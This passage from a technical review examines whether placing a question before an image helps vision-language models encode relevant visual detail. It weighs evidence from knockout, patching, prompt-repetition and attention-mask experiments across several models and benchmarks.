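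These results are consistent with the diffuse shifts in the living-room picture. Abhinandan and colleagues measured the total change at each patch across every direction in the hidden state, including directions that change with any text. A probe or concept vector measures only one chosen direction. If 95 percent of a shift is the same for every question, the remaining 5 percent can still mark the relevant object, and averaging over many controlled pictures makes that part much easier to detect.

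### Whether the answer depends on the changed encoding

To test whether the model needs the later changes, the researchers froze the hidden states of the relevant object's image tokens from a chosen layer onwards, while all other positions continued as usual. They measured the model's preference for the right attribute over the other object's attribute as the gap between their scores before the model turns scores into probabilities. For example, if "red" is right and scores 12, and "green" scores 8, the gap is 4. A fall to 3 would mean that freezing had lowered the model's confidence.

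Freezing from any layer reduced the gap for both colour and shape. The reduction was smaller when freezing began in a later layer, but it still occurred when freezing began in the last few layers, where the amplification is strongest. The researchers conclude that the amplification contributes to the model's answer.

However, freezing an object's tokens blocks all further updates to them, including those that don't depend on the question. Freezing could therefore lower confidence even in an image-first prompt, where the question can't affect the image tokens. A more specific test would replace the object's late states with those from the opposite question. For example, the model could process "left of the blue square" with the left object's late states taken from a run with "right of the blue square". This would remove the question's effect but keep the ordinary processing. The experiment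 measured confidence, so the results don't show how many answers would change.

A second intervention added or subtracted concept vectors at one object's tokens. This changed the final gap much more at the relevant object than at the other, especially in late layers. Adding the relevant object's colour raised confidence and subtracting it lowered confidence. These results show that the model takes the attribute from the right object's tokens. It would probably do the same in an image-first prompt, where the question selects the object through attention, so the results don't establish that the model needs the amplification.

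The concept-vector and freezing experiments used synthetic pictures, which limits what they can show about photographs. Each synthetic object has one colour and one shape and fits into its own block of tokens, while objects in photographs have many features and share patches with their surroundings. The steering vectors did work on photographs. Both models are also small by current standards, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

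*From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between the question and the image tokens more directly, using real videos. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given an Italian-language task of choosing between a correct description of a video and one with a small error, such as a girl walking on a path instead of a carpet. The researchers placed the text before the video and used attention knockout in every layer to stop the video's image tokens from attending to the text. The rest of the model could still use the text.

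If the model relied on question-dependent encoding, this should have weakened its preference for the correct description. Testa and colleagues found an effect mostly when they blocked the whole user text. Blocking only one of the two descriptions made very little difference. The effects were generally smaller than in the opposite test, where they put the video first and stopped parts of the text from attending to it.

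The weak effect may partly come from how they scored the model. They placed each description in the answer position and added up the log-probabilities of its words. The description therefore appeared again after the video, where its words could attend to the image tokens directly. A model processing "the little girl walks on a carpet" there can get information about the carpet from the image tokens, so having encoded the carpet differently beforehand would help little.

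Testa and colleagues also note that text-first prompts are unusual for this model, which could weaken the effect further. They could not run the test on LLaVA-OneVision because its chat template puts the video first whatever order the user chooses.

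## Why question-first prompts often give worse answers

Putting the question before the image usually makes general-purpose models less accurate, even though it helps them encode the relevant parts of the image. For example, when "What object is left of the blue square?" comes first, the image tokens on that object represent its colour and shape more strongly. But the model also has to combine the image with the question, and the question-first order can harm that step more than it helps the encoding.

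Most of the evidence suggests that models need a copy of the question after the image, so that the question's tokens can collect visual information. Putting the question first also changes the image states, which may do some harm, mainly on perception tasks, but experiments haven't yet separated this from the effect of an unfamiliar prompt format.

The table gives three possible causes of the lower accuracy and what each one predicts.

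| Explanation | What goes wrong | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The whole image lies between the question and the answer position, which makes too little use of the question | A copy of the question next to the answer restores accuracy, and larger images cause larger losses |
| Unfamiliar format | The model met few prompts of this kind in training | Accuracy depends on how closely the prompt resembles the training prompts, even at equal distances |
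| Damaged encoding | The question changes the image states in a way that removes useful evidence | Accuracy stays low when a second copy of the question follows the image |

The last prediction holds because a second copy after the image leaves the question-first image states unchanged.

### How much the answer position attends to the question

Abhinandan and colleagues measured attention from the answer position in Qwen3-VL-8B on 150 yes/no items from NaturalBench. They chose items that the model answered correctly with the image first and wrongly with the question first. They also used the logit lens to track the leading answer across layers.

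| Measure | Image-first | Question-first | Question on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak attention to the question | 0.148 | 0.068 | 0.144 |
| Final probability of the correct answer | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Early commitment to a wrong answer | 2% | 41% | 17% |

Peak attention to the image rose from 0.094 to 0.237 when the question came first. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the image tokens absorb information from the question, but the answer position then makes too little use of the question itself. This supports the distance explanation.

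The final probabilities had to differ because the researchers picked items by their final answers, and the early commitments are partly a result of the same choice. This selection didn't guarantee a difference in attention, but the difference may be larger on these items than on typical questions.

Low attention to the question also doesn't prove that the answer position lacks information about it. In a question-first prompt, the image tokens can attend to the question, so the answer position can get information about the question by attending to the image tokens.

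Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Replay Before You Reply* that image tokens can carry information about the question. They gave six models an image, a question and a second copy of the image, then let the answer position attend only to the second copy and a short answer cue. The models kept 81 to 103 percent of the accuracy gain that the ordinary prompt gave over the cue alone. But the question could attend to the first copy of the image, which is impossible in a question-first prompt, so image tokens may be a poorer source of information about the question in that order.

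### What happens when attention is blocked

Abhinandan and colleagues then used attention knockout on 250 yes/no items that they had not selected by outcome. The table shows how blocking one link from the answer position changed accuracy.

| Blocked link | Image-first (0.588 before blocking) | Question-first (0.576 before blocking) |
|---|---|---|
| To the question | −0.056 | +0.004 |
| To the image | 0.000 | −0.096 |
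| To random text of the same length as the question | −0.008 | +0.004 |

The direct link to the question or the image mattered only when that input came second. Both drops are statistically significant but small, at 14 out of 250 answers for the question and 24 for the image.

In a question-first prompt, the causal mask prevents the question tokens from collecting visual information, so the answer position has to get it from the image tokens or from any formatting tokens that follow the image. This makes the pattern likely regardless of what causes the lower accuracy.

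The experiment therefore shows that the two orders use different routes, but it does not show that the question-first route gives worse answers. Before blocking, the number of correct answers differed by only three between the orders, so this sample contains almost no loss of accuracy to explain.

The gap between question-first and image-first prompts grows with image size, which gives the distance explanation limited support. Most of the gap was already present at 64 image tokens, and a fivefold increase in distance added only 3 points. The question can also alter more image states when the image is larger, so damaged encoding could produce the same trend.

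### Repairs that use an image-first run

Gupta and Gandelsman used activation patching on the answer position alone. In InternVL2-8B, they copied that position's state from the image-first run into the question-first run, one layer at a time, and counted how often this corrected answers that were wrong only when the question came first.

Patching before layer 17 corrected few answers. The share corrected rose sharply around layers 18 to 20 and then levelled off. The pattern was the same across three benchmarks, which supplied 487, 250 and 700 errors, and was similar in Qwen3-VL-8B.

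Copying the answer position's state from the image-first run into the question-first run shows the depth at which that state holds enough information for a correct answer. It can't show whether altered image states caused the error, because the copied state already contains the result of earlier processing. For example, if the correct answer is "left", the copied state may already represent "left" by layer 20, so it would correct the answer whether the original problem was distance, format or encoding. Patching after the final layer must reproduce the image-first answer, because that state alone determines the output.

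To test whether the image states cause the worse answers, researchers would have to copy the image tokens' states from the image-first run into the question-first run and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. They would also have to account for the image's different position in the sequence.

Gupta and Gandelsman also reduced the gap with test-time training, which briefly trains the model on each test question without using the correct answer. The model answers the question in both orders, and a training step then moves its question-first probabilities $p_Q$ towards its image-first probabilities $p_I$. The training loss is

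$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_I \,\|\, p_Q) = \sum_a p_I(a)\log\frac{p_I(a)}{p_Q(a)}$$

where $a$ runs over the possible answers. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. After three to five steps, the researchers record the new answers and restore the original weights.

Question-first accuracy rose by 4 to 26 points across nine combinations of model and benchmark. On MMStar, InternVL2-8B went from 35.5 to 61.5 percent, nearly matching its original image-first score of 61.6. A model that had learned to copy its image-first answers would do about as well, so the recovery doesn't show what was wrong with the question-first run.

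It also does not confirm Gupta and Gandelsman's suggestion that the fault lies in the middle layers, because training any of six blocks of layers, from layers 5–9 to layers 20–24, brought the MMStar score to between 60.7 and 61.7 percent.

The method may do more than copy the image-first predictions. Image-first accuracy rose slightly in seven of the nine combinations. When the researchers calculated the image-first probabilities only once, instead of after every step, question-first accuracy on MMStar reached only 43.9 percent. They suggest that the training also sharpens the image-first predictions, which then provide a stronger target. Asking the adapted model a different question before restoring its weights would show whether it had learned more than one answer.

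Gan and colleagues combined the two orders without any training. Their dual-order decoding runs both prompts side by side and takes the 16 most probable next tokens from the question-first run. It then scores each candidate $v$ with both sets of probabilities:

$$\text{score}(v) = (1-\beta)\log p_Q(v) + \beta\log p_I(v)$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, both runs have equal weight, but the more confident run tends to determine the answer. For example, if the question-first run gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.4, while the image-first run gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the scores are about −1.41 for "Yes" and −0.51 for "No", so the model answers "No".

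Across eight benchmarks, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's question-first average from 53.4 to 62.9 percent, compared with 62.2 percent for the image-first prompt alone. The small advantage over image-first suggests that the question-first run contributes some useful information. The method also generates every answer in two parallel runs, which adds to the delay.

For images placed halfway through the text, Gan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, so the score comes entirely from the image-first run and the other run only supplies a list of 32 candidates. Recovering image-first accuracy in this way is weak evidence about why the original order did worse.

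Their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is slightly more informative. They trained the same models on extra data that interleaves images and text, which should improve question-first accuracy if the problem is that the format is unfamiliar. The change in question-first accuracy ranged from −5.7 to +5.9 points across benchmarks, and the average fell slightly for both models. This is only weak evidence against the unfamiliar-format explanation, because interleaved documents don't necessarily place questions before images.

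### Asking the question on both sides of the image

Repeating the question after the image is a better test of the damaged-encoding explanation, because it leaves the altered image states in place. Abhinandan and colleagues tried this, and also tried repeating both the image and the question. The table gives group accuracy in percent.

| Model and benchmark | Question-first | Image-first | Question on both sides | Image and question twice |
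|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, NaturalBench | 27.0 | 35.1 | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| InternVL3-8B, NaturalBench | 27.6 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, NaturalBench | 0.0 | 12.3 | 12.0 | not possible |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, NaturalBench | 10.2 | 27.7 | 19.1 | 27.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B, NaturalBench | 23.2 | 22.6 | 25.3 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Winoground | 22.3 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B, Winoground | 21.3 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 31.8 |

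In Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-1.5, adding a second question recovered all or nearly all of the NaturalBench loss, and sometimes more. The recovery was most striking in LLaVA-1.5, which had answered "Yes" to everything with the question first. The image states were the same with and without the second question, so damage to them can't be the main cause of the original loss in these models. Some damage could still be present but offset by a benefit from question-dependent encoding.

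The repeated question has to contain the actual question. When Abhinandan and colleagues replaced it with a short cue, Qwen3-VL scored only 29.2 percent on NaturalBench. Adding 5, 40 or 120 padding tokens after the question in a question-first prompt left accuracy at about 26.6 percent, so extra tokens alone don't explain the gain from repeating the question.

On Winoground, putting the question both before and after the image scored higher than putting it only after, by 5.7 points in Qwen3-VL and 4.5 points in Gemma. The first copy may therefore improve the image encoding when a second copy follows the image. But repeating text can help by itself. Ruling this out would require a comparison with prompts that put both copies after the image, where the question can't affect the image encoding. Zhang and colleagues tested such prompts on 12 other benchmarks and found an average gain of 0.3 points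 over asking the question once.

The advantage also didn't extend to every task. Qwen3-VL scored 82.1 on VQAv2's free-form questions with the question on both sides of the image, compared with 83.4 with the image first.

### The second question does not have to be next to the answer

Abhinandan and colleagues attribute the recovery to the short distance between the second question and the answer. Their results with other prompts suggest that this distance matters less than whether a question comes after an image. The table shows Qwen3-VL's group accuracy on NaturalBench for seven sequences, each following the system message.

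| Sequence | Group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Question, image | 27.0 |
| Question, image, image | 28.1 |
| Question, image, question | 35.0 |
| Question, image, question, image | 35.4 |
| Question, image, question, image, question | 35.2 |
| Image, question | 35.1 |
| Image, question, image, question | 37.4 |

The sequence "question, image, question, image" scored 8.4 points higher than an ordinary question-first prompt, even though both end with a whole image and so place the nearest question equally far from the answer. Adding a third question next to the answer didn't improve accuracy. Removing the question between the two images lowered accuracy to 28.1 percent, so the extra image can't explain the gain.

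Zhang and colleagues found a similar result with the order "image, question, image", which scored 0.5 points higher on average across three model families than the ordinary image-first prompt. The order "question, image" also ends with an image, but it lowered the average score of every Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 model they tested by 2.1 to 6.3 points.

Distance alone therefore can't account for most of the loss. Putting the question after the image plausibly helps because the question tokens can then attend to the image and store information from it. The answer position can use this combined information, even from far away. This fits the earlier knockout results for LLaVA models, where visual information reached the answer mainly through the question tokens.

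The unfamiliar-format explanation also fits these results, because every sequence that scored 35 percent or more contains an image followed by a question, as in most training data. The sequences "image, question, image, question" (37.4 percent) and "question, image, question, image" (35.4 percent) have the same content, and Abhinandan and colleagues favour this explanation for the 2-point difference between them.

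But those two sequences also differ in how the image is encoded. In the better one, the first copy of the image comes before any question, so the model can use a question-independent encoding as well as a question-dependent one. In the other, both encodings depend on the question. If question-dependent encoding loses some evidence, that loss would produce the same difference.

### Where a second question does not repair the loss

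Repeating the question after the image, right before the answer, recovered only about half of the points that Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost on NaturalBench when the question came first. The model scored 19.1 percent, still 8.6 points below its image-first score. Showing both the image and the question twice brought the score back to 27.6 percent. That prompt restores the familiar image-first opening and also adds an image encoded before any question, so it is unclear which of the two the model needed.

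Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem on seven benchmarks that test reasoning, such as mathematics and logic puzzles, and five that test perception, such as reading text and understanding diagrams. The table gives average scores for two of their models.

| Model and type of task | Image-first | Question-first | Question on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, reasoning | 54.6 | 53.8 | 55.8 |
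| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, perception | 78.8 | 74.9 | 75.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, reasoning | 36.6 | 35.2 | 33.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, perception | 70.1 | 65.7 | 66.1 |

On perception tasks, each model lost about 4 points when the question came first, and a second question recovered only about half a point. The damaged-encoding explanation predicts this, since the image states are still altered and perception tasks depend heavily on visual detail. On reasoning tasks, the second question more than recovered the loss in Qwen2.5-VL-32B but pushed Gemma-3-12B below its question-first score.

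A third model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, scored 62.5 across all the benchmarks with the question on both sides, just below its image-first score of 62.8.

These losses could also come from the format. A prompt that opens with a question and repeats it after the image may be rare in training, and the repeated text here included answer options and instructions. In Gan and colleagues' attention maps, image tokens in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B attended little to the text before them, which gives some reason to doubt that this text severely damages the image encoding. But even a little attention can change a state in ways that matter, so copying image states from image-first prompts into these prompts would be a much better test than attention maps.

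Results for Gemma also depend on the benchmark. Gemma-3-27B had no measurable gap between the orders on Abhinandan and colleagues' yes/no questions and caption matching, but it lost 4.2 points with the question first in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The first result therefore doesn't show that the model handles both orders equally well.

### What a second image adds

Showing both the image and the question twice gives the most consistent gains. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model's average score across 12 benchmarks rose, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. For nine of the models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain excluded zero.

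Only part of this gain can come from question-dependent encoding. When Zhang and colleagues added only a second copy of the image, the average gain was 0.4 points with the copy before the question and 0.5 points with it after. Only the later copy can attend to the question, so that ability added about 0.1 points. This difference was larger in Qwen2.5-VL models (0.8 against 0.4 points) and slightly negative in MiniCPM models.

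A second image can help even if it is blank. Adding a plain white image between two copies of the question raised MiniCPM-o 4.5's reasoning score by 1.6 points. The score was also 1.1 points higher than with a second copy of the real image. The white image adds no information about the real one, so it probably helps by giving the model extra positions at which to process the earlier image and question.

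The effect varies by model. The same white image raised the reasoning score by 0.9 points in Gemma-3-12B and by only 0.1 points in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. This variation may explain why padding had no effect on Qwen3-VL, though that test also used a different kind of prompt.

Familiarity with the prompt format also matters. Zhang and colleagues started with a version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B trained only on single images. Showing the image and question twice lowered its average score from 48.5 to 47.7. After 5,000 more training steps with repeated prompts, it scored 49.7 on repeated prompts. The same amount of extra training with ordinary prompts instead brought it to 49.0 on ordinary prompts.

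Repeating the question alone makes a Qwen3-VL prompt only about 1 percent longer, according to Abhinandan and colleagues. Repeating the image too nearly doubles the key-value cache and requires 3.9 times as much attention computation to process the prompt. The increase in response time can be much smaller than the increase in computation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the average response time changed by no more than 0.16 seconds in any of three model families, partly because most models wrote shorter answers.

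Repetition can also make a model worse at locating objects. On RefCOCOg, where the model must find the object that a phrase describes, accuracy fell by 1.1 points when the image and question appeared twice.

### Repeated questions in text-only prompts

A question can also go before or after a long text in a text-only prompt, so text-only experiments can help show which benefits of repeating the question are specific to images. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave models lists of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one identifier. The original prompt put the question after the list, and the researchers added a second copy before the list.

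With the extra copy of the question, all the models were nearly perfect, and GPT-3.5-Turbo got every answer right on the longest list. Without it, the worst score was 45.6 percent. Because the model already had the question right before the answer, the improvement is good evidence that encoding material after a question can help. The task is unusually well suited to this, since the model can check each pair against the requested identifier as it processes it.

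The extra copy of the question made little difference when the models had to answer from a set of documents. Accuracy rose slightly when the relevant document came first and fell slightly otherwise. In another test, described in *Found in the Middle* (2024), the question came before and after the documents, and the model still made poor use of those in the middle.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) repeated the whole prompt instead of just the question. Across seven models, this significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly lowered it. In one test, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21 to 97 percent. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help.

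Repetition produced larger gains when the answer options came before the question. In that order, the model first processes the options without the question, and repetition lets it process them again with the question available. This resembles showing the model an image a second time.

When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt made little difference, with 5 significant improvements, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues point out that written reasoning often already begins by restating the prompt. Repetition may still help with images, because written reasoning can restate a question but can't recompute the image tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Zhang and colleagues found that showing the image and question twice added 1.3 points when the model answered directly and 1.4 points when it could reason first.

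Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, tested five models on three reading-comprehension datasets and found no significant benefit from repeating only the question. The standard prompt put the passage before the question, so the question tokens could already attend to the whole passage. On one dataset, most models scored above 90 percent, which left little room for improvement.

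Adding a copy of the question before the passage changed accuracy by no more than 3 points in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Encoding a text passage after the question therefore seems to do little harm when the question is repeated after the passage. None of these results shows a drop as large as the 8.6-point shortfall in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the cause of that shortfall may be specific to how that model learned to process images.

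## Models built so that image encoding can use the question

In an existing model, a question can influence the image tokens only if the prompt puts it before the image. This order is often unfamiliar to the model, and it prevents the question tokens from attending to the image. Developers can avoid both problems by changing the model. They can change the attention mask so that image tokens can attend to a question placed after the image, next to the answer. They can also feed the question to the connector or the vision encoder, before the image reaches the decoder.

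Models trained so that image encoding can use the question usually beat ordinary models trained on the same data, but it is less clear how much of the gain comes from the question. In the most detailed comparison of masks, about half of the gain also appeared when image tokens could attend only to one another.

### A mask that opens the image to a later question

Wang and colleagues call their mask modality-mutual attention. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of image positions and $\mathcal{Q}$ the set of question positions after them, the mask is

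$$M'_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0, & j \leq i \ \text{ or } \ (i, j) \in \mathcal{I} \times \mathcal{Q} \\ -\infty, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The condition $j \leq i$ is the ordinary causal mask, and the other condition lets every image token attend to every question token. The image tokens still can't attend to the answer, which the model has to predict.

Wang and colleagues use the mask only for fine-tuning. Their pretraining data consists of images with captions and no questions, so letting image tokens attend to the text would reveal the words that the model has to predict. With the caption "a dog runs", an image token could attend to "dog" in one layer, and the token "a" could attend to that image token in the next. Information about "dog" would then reach the position where the model has to predict that word.

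In the earlier example with 2,305 image tokens and 27 question tokens, the mask adds 2,305 × 27 = 62,235 links, about 2 percent of the number a causal mask allows. Letting every image token attend to all later image tokens would add about 2.66 million links, nearly doubling the total.

To test the mask, Wang and colleagues trained three small language models (Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5-3B) to process images, with 144 tokens per image. They trained each model with several masks, using the same data and number of steps. One alternative, the image-only mask, lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions but not to the question. The table shows scores averaged over the three models.

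| Benchmark | Causal mask | Image-only mask | Modality-mutual mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general) | 62.8 | 66.4 | 69.9 |
| SEED-Bench (general) | 63.4 | 64.0 | 66.7 |
| LLaVA-Bench (conversation) | 46.2 | 52.1 | 58.0 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 28.8 | 33.2 | 39.1 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 22.9 | 21.9 | 25.4 |
| POPE (absent objects) | 78.1 | 80.5 | 82.1 |
| MM-Vet (mixed skills) | 24.1 | 29.1 | 30.3 |
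| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 47.7 | 48.9 | 50.4 |
| CV-Bench 2D (counting, spatial relations) | 44.7 | 51.8 | 55.1 |
| CV-Bench 3D (depth, distance) | 53.8 | 58.4 | 61.1 |

The modality-mutual mask has the highest average on every benchmark. Wang and colleagues report a relative gain of 6.2 percent (equivalent to a rise from 50 to 53.1) over the better of two alternative masks, neither of which gives the image tokens access to the question. The average gain over the causal mask is 6.6 points across the ten benchmarks in the table.

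The mask also helped newer language models. On the benchmarks that depend most on vision, the average rose from 46.0 to 54.9 with Qwen3-1.7B and from 64.3 to 68.0 with Qwen3-8B.

### How much of the gain comes from the question

The image-only mask raised the ten-benchmark average by 3.4 points. Concentric causal attention, an existing method that rearranges the positions and masks of the image tokens, raised it by 3.6. Neither gain came from access to the question, because the image tokens couldn't attend to it. The modality-mutual mask raised the average by 6.6 points, but its 3.2-point lead over the image-only mask is a better estimate of what access to the question adds.

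Even those 3.2 points may not all come from the question's content, because the question tokens can also relay information between parts of the image. A question token attends to the whole image in one layer, and an early image token can attend to that question token in the next. In the earlier three-number example, with image values of 1 and 3 and a question value of 5, the first image token becomes 4 after one layer with this mask and 10 after two. Changing the second image value from 3 to 6 leaves the first token at 4 after one layer but raises it to 10.5 after two, because the question token has passed on information about the later part of the image.

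A simple control would let the image tokens attend to a fixed, neutral sentence after the image, but not to the question. That sentence could relay visual information without carrying information about the question. Another test would let the image tokens in the trained model attend to a different question from the one the model has to answer. If the model uses the question to encode the image, this mismatch should lower its accuracy.

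Wang and colleagues let the image tokens attend to 0, 10, 30, 50 or 100 percent of the text. Scores on MMBench, MMMU and POPE rose steadily as access increased. This would be expected if the question guides the image encoding, but the gains could also come from having more text tokens to relay information.

The benchmark results are slightly at odds with the idea that the question guides which visual details the image tokens encode. POPE's questions ask whether a named object is in the picture, so access to the question during image encoding should help. Yet the modality-mutual mask beat the image-only mask by only 1.6 points on POPE, compared with 5.9 points on MMMU, which relies much more on knowledge. The larger gain also came where image tokens attended less to the text. Their attention to the text peaked at 0.08 on MMMU, but averaged 0.24 for nouns on POPE.

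The MMMU result may also rest on few questions. For Phi-3.5-mini, every per-subject score with the causal and modality-mutual masks is a multiple of 20 percent, which is consistent with five questions in each of 30 subjects. The rise from 31.1 to 39.4 percent would then be about 12 more correct answers. The scores for concentric causal attention are consistent with 30 questions per subject, so the methods may not have been tested on the same set of questions.

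Results for individual skills are also mixed. On SEED-Bench, Phi-3.5-mini scored 72.2 percent on interactions between objects with the modality-mutual mask and 63.5 percent with the image-only mask. The scores differed by only half a point on spatial relations, and the model scored 5.5 points lower with the modality-mutual mask on reading text in images.

### Training on both orders

Training on both orders can also expose a model to question-dependent encoding while keeping the causal mask. Wang and colleagues tested dual-order training, which runs each training stage once with the text first and then once with the image first. This doubles the training time.

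Compared with ordinary image-first training, the average over the three language models rose from 78.1 to 80.9 on POPE and from 44.7 to 50.2 on CV-Bench 2D, but fell from 62.8 to 45.8 on MMBench. Doubling the number of fine-tuning steps raised the MMBench score to 56.1, still below the image-first score. The average over all ten benchmarks was 0.6 points lower than with image-first training.

Wang and colleagues tested these models with the image first and a causal mask, so the image tokens had no access to the question. Any gain must therefore come from what the weights learned in training. Wang and colleagues treat the gains as evidence that the image tokens should have access to the text. The experiment shows that text-first training examples can change a model's general skills, but it provides little evidence on whether question-dependent encoding improves an answer.

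Gan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL with the question before the image, after fine-tuning it on documents that interleave images and text. Putting the question first didn't improve average accuracy, and its effects weren't consistent between the two model sizes. Accuracy on ScienceQA fell by 5.6 points in the 3-billion-parameter model and rose by 2.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter one. On VLMs-are-Blind, a test of fine visual detail, the smaller model gained 1.7 points and the larger one lost 4.4.

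The text before a picture in such a document rarely contains a question that the picture answers, so this is a weak test of question-first training. The interface-grounding and surgical models described earlier were trained on text that specified the task, and both gained a few points when that text came first. They are better evidence that question-first training can help a model with a causal mask.

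### Opening the mask of a finished model

Pei and colleagues took released LLaVA models, which had been trained with a causal mask, and changed only the mask at test time, without retraining. They used three masks, which let image tokens attend to later text tokens, later image tokens, or both.

A trained model apparently still works when the mask is opened for image tokens, but not when it is opened for text tokens. On ALFRED, a benchmark of instructions for household tasks, opening the mask for image tokens changed the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 15.29 to 15.55, while opening it for text tokens reduced the score to 0.11.

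The main result for access to the text is that scores rose from 32.0 to 38.5 percent on a test the paper calls TextVQA. The citation and the matching scores in the full results suggest that the test was TQA, a set of questions about textbooks. The table gives accuracy for TQA and two other tests that involve reading.

| Test and model size | Causal mask | Later text open | Later image open | Both open |
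|---|---|---|---|---|
| TQA, 7B | 32.0 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| TQA, 13B | 49.5 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| OCR-VQA (book covers), 7B | 22.5 | 23.0 | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| OCR-VQA, 13B | 45.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| DocVQA (documents), 7B | 45.0 | 44.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| DocVQA, 13B | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 46.0 |

In the smaller model, access to later image tokens raised the TQA score by the same amount as access to the text did. In the larger model, it raised the score slightly more than access to the text did. Each test has 200 questions, so the 0.5-point gain on OCR-VQA is one more correct answer, which is too small to show an improvement by itself. With the same mask, the larger model answered eight fewer questions correctly on that test.

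Pei and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation, and its results suggest that the question plays an even smaller role. For each image token, the method calculates how strongly the token would attend to later positions, condenses these scores into one number and adds it to the token's score for the first position. The image token never receives the values stored at the later positions. The question can therefore change how much attention image tokens give the first token, but its content can't reach them directly.

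With this method, the smaller model still scored between 37.5 and 38.5 percent on TQA, depending on which later positions contributed to the number. Most of the 6.5-point gain therefore doesn't require the image tokens to receive information from the question. Shifting attention towards the first token may help in some other way, for example by reducing attention to distracting parts of the image.

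These tests can't rule out a benefit from question-dependent encoding, because the models were not trained with the new links. But they show that a better score after opening a mask is weak evidence of such a benefit.

### Two-way attention within the image

The image-only mask added 3.4 points when Wang and colleagues trained the language model with it. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, found no such gain with a frozen language model. They connected Qwen3-14B to a vision encoder and trained only the connector, which had about 50 million parameters. They varied the mask and whether the image came inside the user's message or at the start of the sequence.

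| Image position | Attention within the image | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | BLINK, single images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | Causal | 55.3 | 33.2 | 49.7 |
| In the user's message | Two-way | 53.4 | 33.6 | 48.6 |
| Start of the sequence | Causal | 54.0 | 32.5 | 48.3 |
| Start of the sequence | Two-way | 51.8 | 32.8 | 48.8 |

None of the four versions let the image tokens attend to the question. Two-way attention changed the scores by between −2.2 and +0.5 points, differences that chance could produce on tests of this size. In every run the training loss stayed on a plateau for hundreds of steps and then dropped sharply. With the image in the user's message, the drop came later with two-way attention (step 765) than with causal attention (step 647), but Lee and colleagues ran each version only once, so this difference could also be luck.

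The two studies differ in their language models, connectors and training data, so the frozen weights may not explain the different results. The weights could plausibly matter, though, because a language model trained with a causal mask was not trained to combine information from later positions, and training a small connector can't give it that ability.

The image-only mask is an important control because it is easily mistaken for a mask that lets image tokens attend to the question. Gemma 3 uses an image-only mask, so image tokens attending to a later question can't explain why it showed no order gap in one of the earlier comparisons.

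### Training the whole model with an open mask

Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *PaliGemma*, gave the language model far more training with an open mask. PaliGemma is a 3-billion-parameter model from Google that uses a prefix-LM mask, which is causal only over the answer. The developers wanted the image tokens to be able to "lookahead" at the task and update their states accordingly. They trained the whole model on a billion examples, and nearly all of the training tasks begin with a short instruction such as "detect", "segment" or "caption".

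To check the mask, they trained three versions on 100 million examples each and then fine-tuned them on a wide range of tasks:

- The standard version had the prefix-LM mask.
- One alternative made the question causal but kept two-way attention within the image.
- The other alternative made both the question and the image causal.

The prefix-LM version did clearly better on average than either alternative. This is good evidence that letting all input tokens attend to each other helps a model that trains with this mask from the start of its multimodal training. The most useful comparison is with the alternative that kept two-way attention within the image, because both versions have that attention and so it can't explain the difference.

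This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of letting the image attend to the question. Making the question causal also stops its early words from attending to its later ones. In "What is he holding?", the word "What" can attend to "holding" with a prefix-LM mask but not with a causal one. Some of the prefix-LM mask's advantage could therefore come from a better encoding of the question. Testing a mask that lets the question's words attend to each other but stops the image from attending to them would separate the two effects.

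A prefix-LM mask also limits the training signal to the answer, because a model can't usefully learn to predict the words of a question if each position already has access to the later ones. This limit didn't hurt PaliGemma. When Beyer and colleagues trained a causal version to predict the question as well, average performance fell.

Google's later Gemma 3 models use two-way attention within the image and causal attention for text instead of PaliGemma's full mask. This is much like the alternative that did worse in PaliGemma's test. However, PaliGemma is a base model that developers fine-tune for tasks with one input and one output, whereas Gemma 3 also has to handle conversations, where several questions can follow one image.

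### Giving the question to the connector

A mask can change how the model processes an image only after the image enters the decoder. By then, the model may already have done much of the work needed for simple recognition. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate an object from its background in the image tokens entering GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters. The probe scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and the decoder's 78 layers added at most 0.03. If useful detail is lost before the decoder, the question can help preserve it only by reaching an earlier part of the model.

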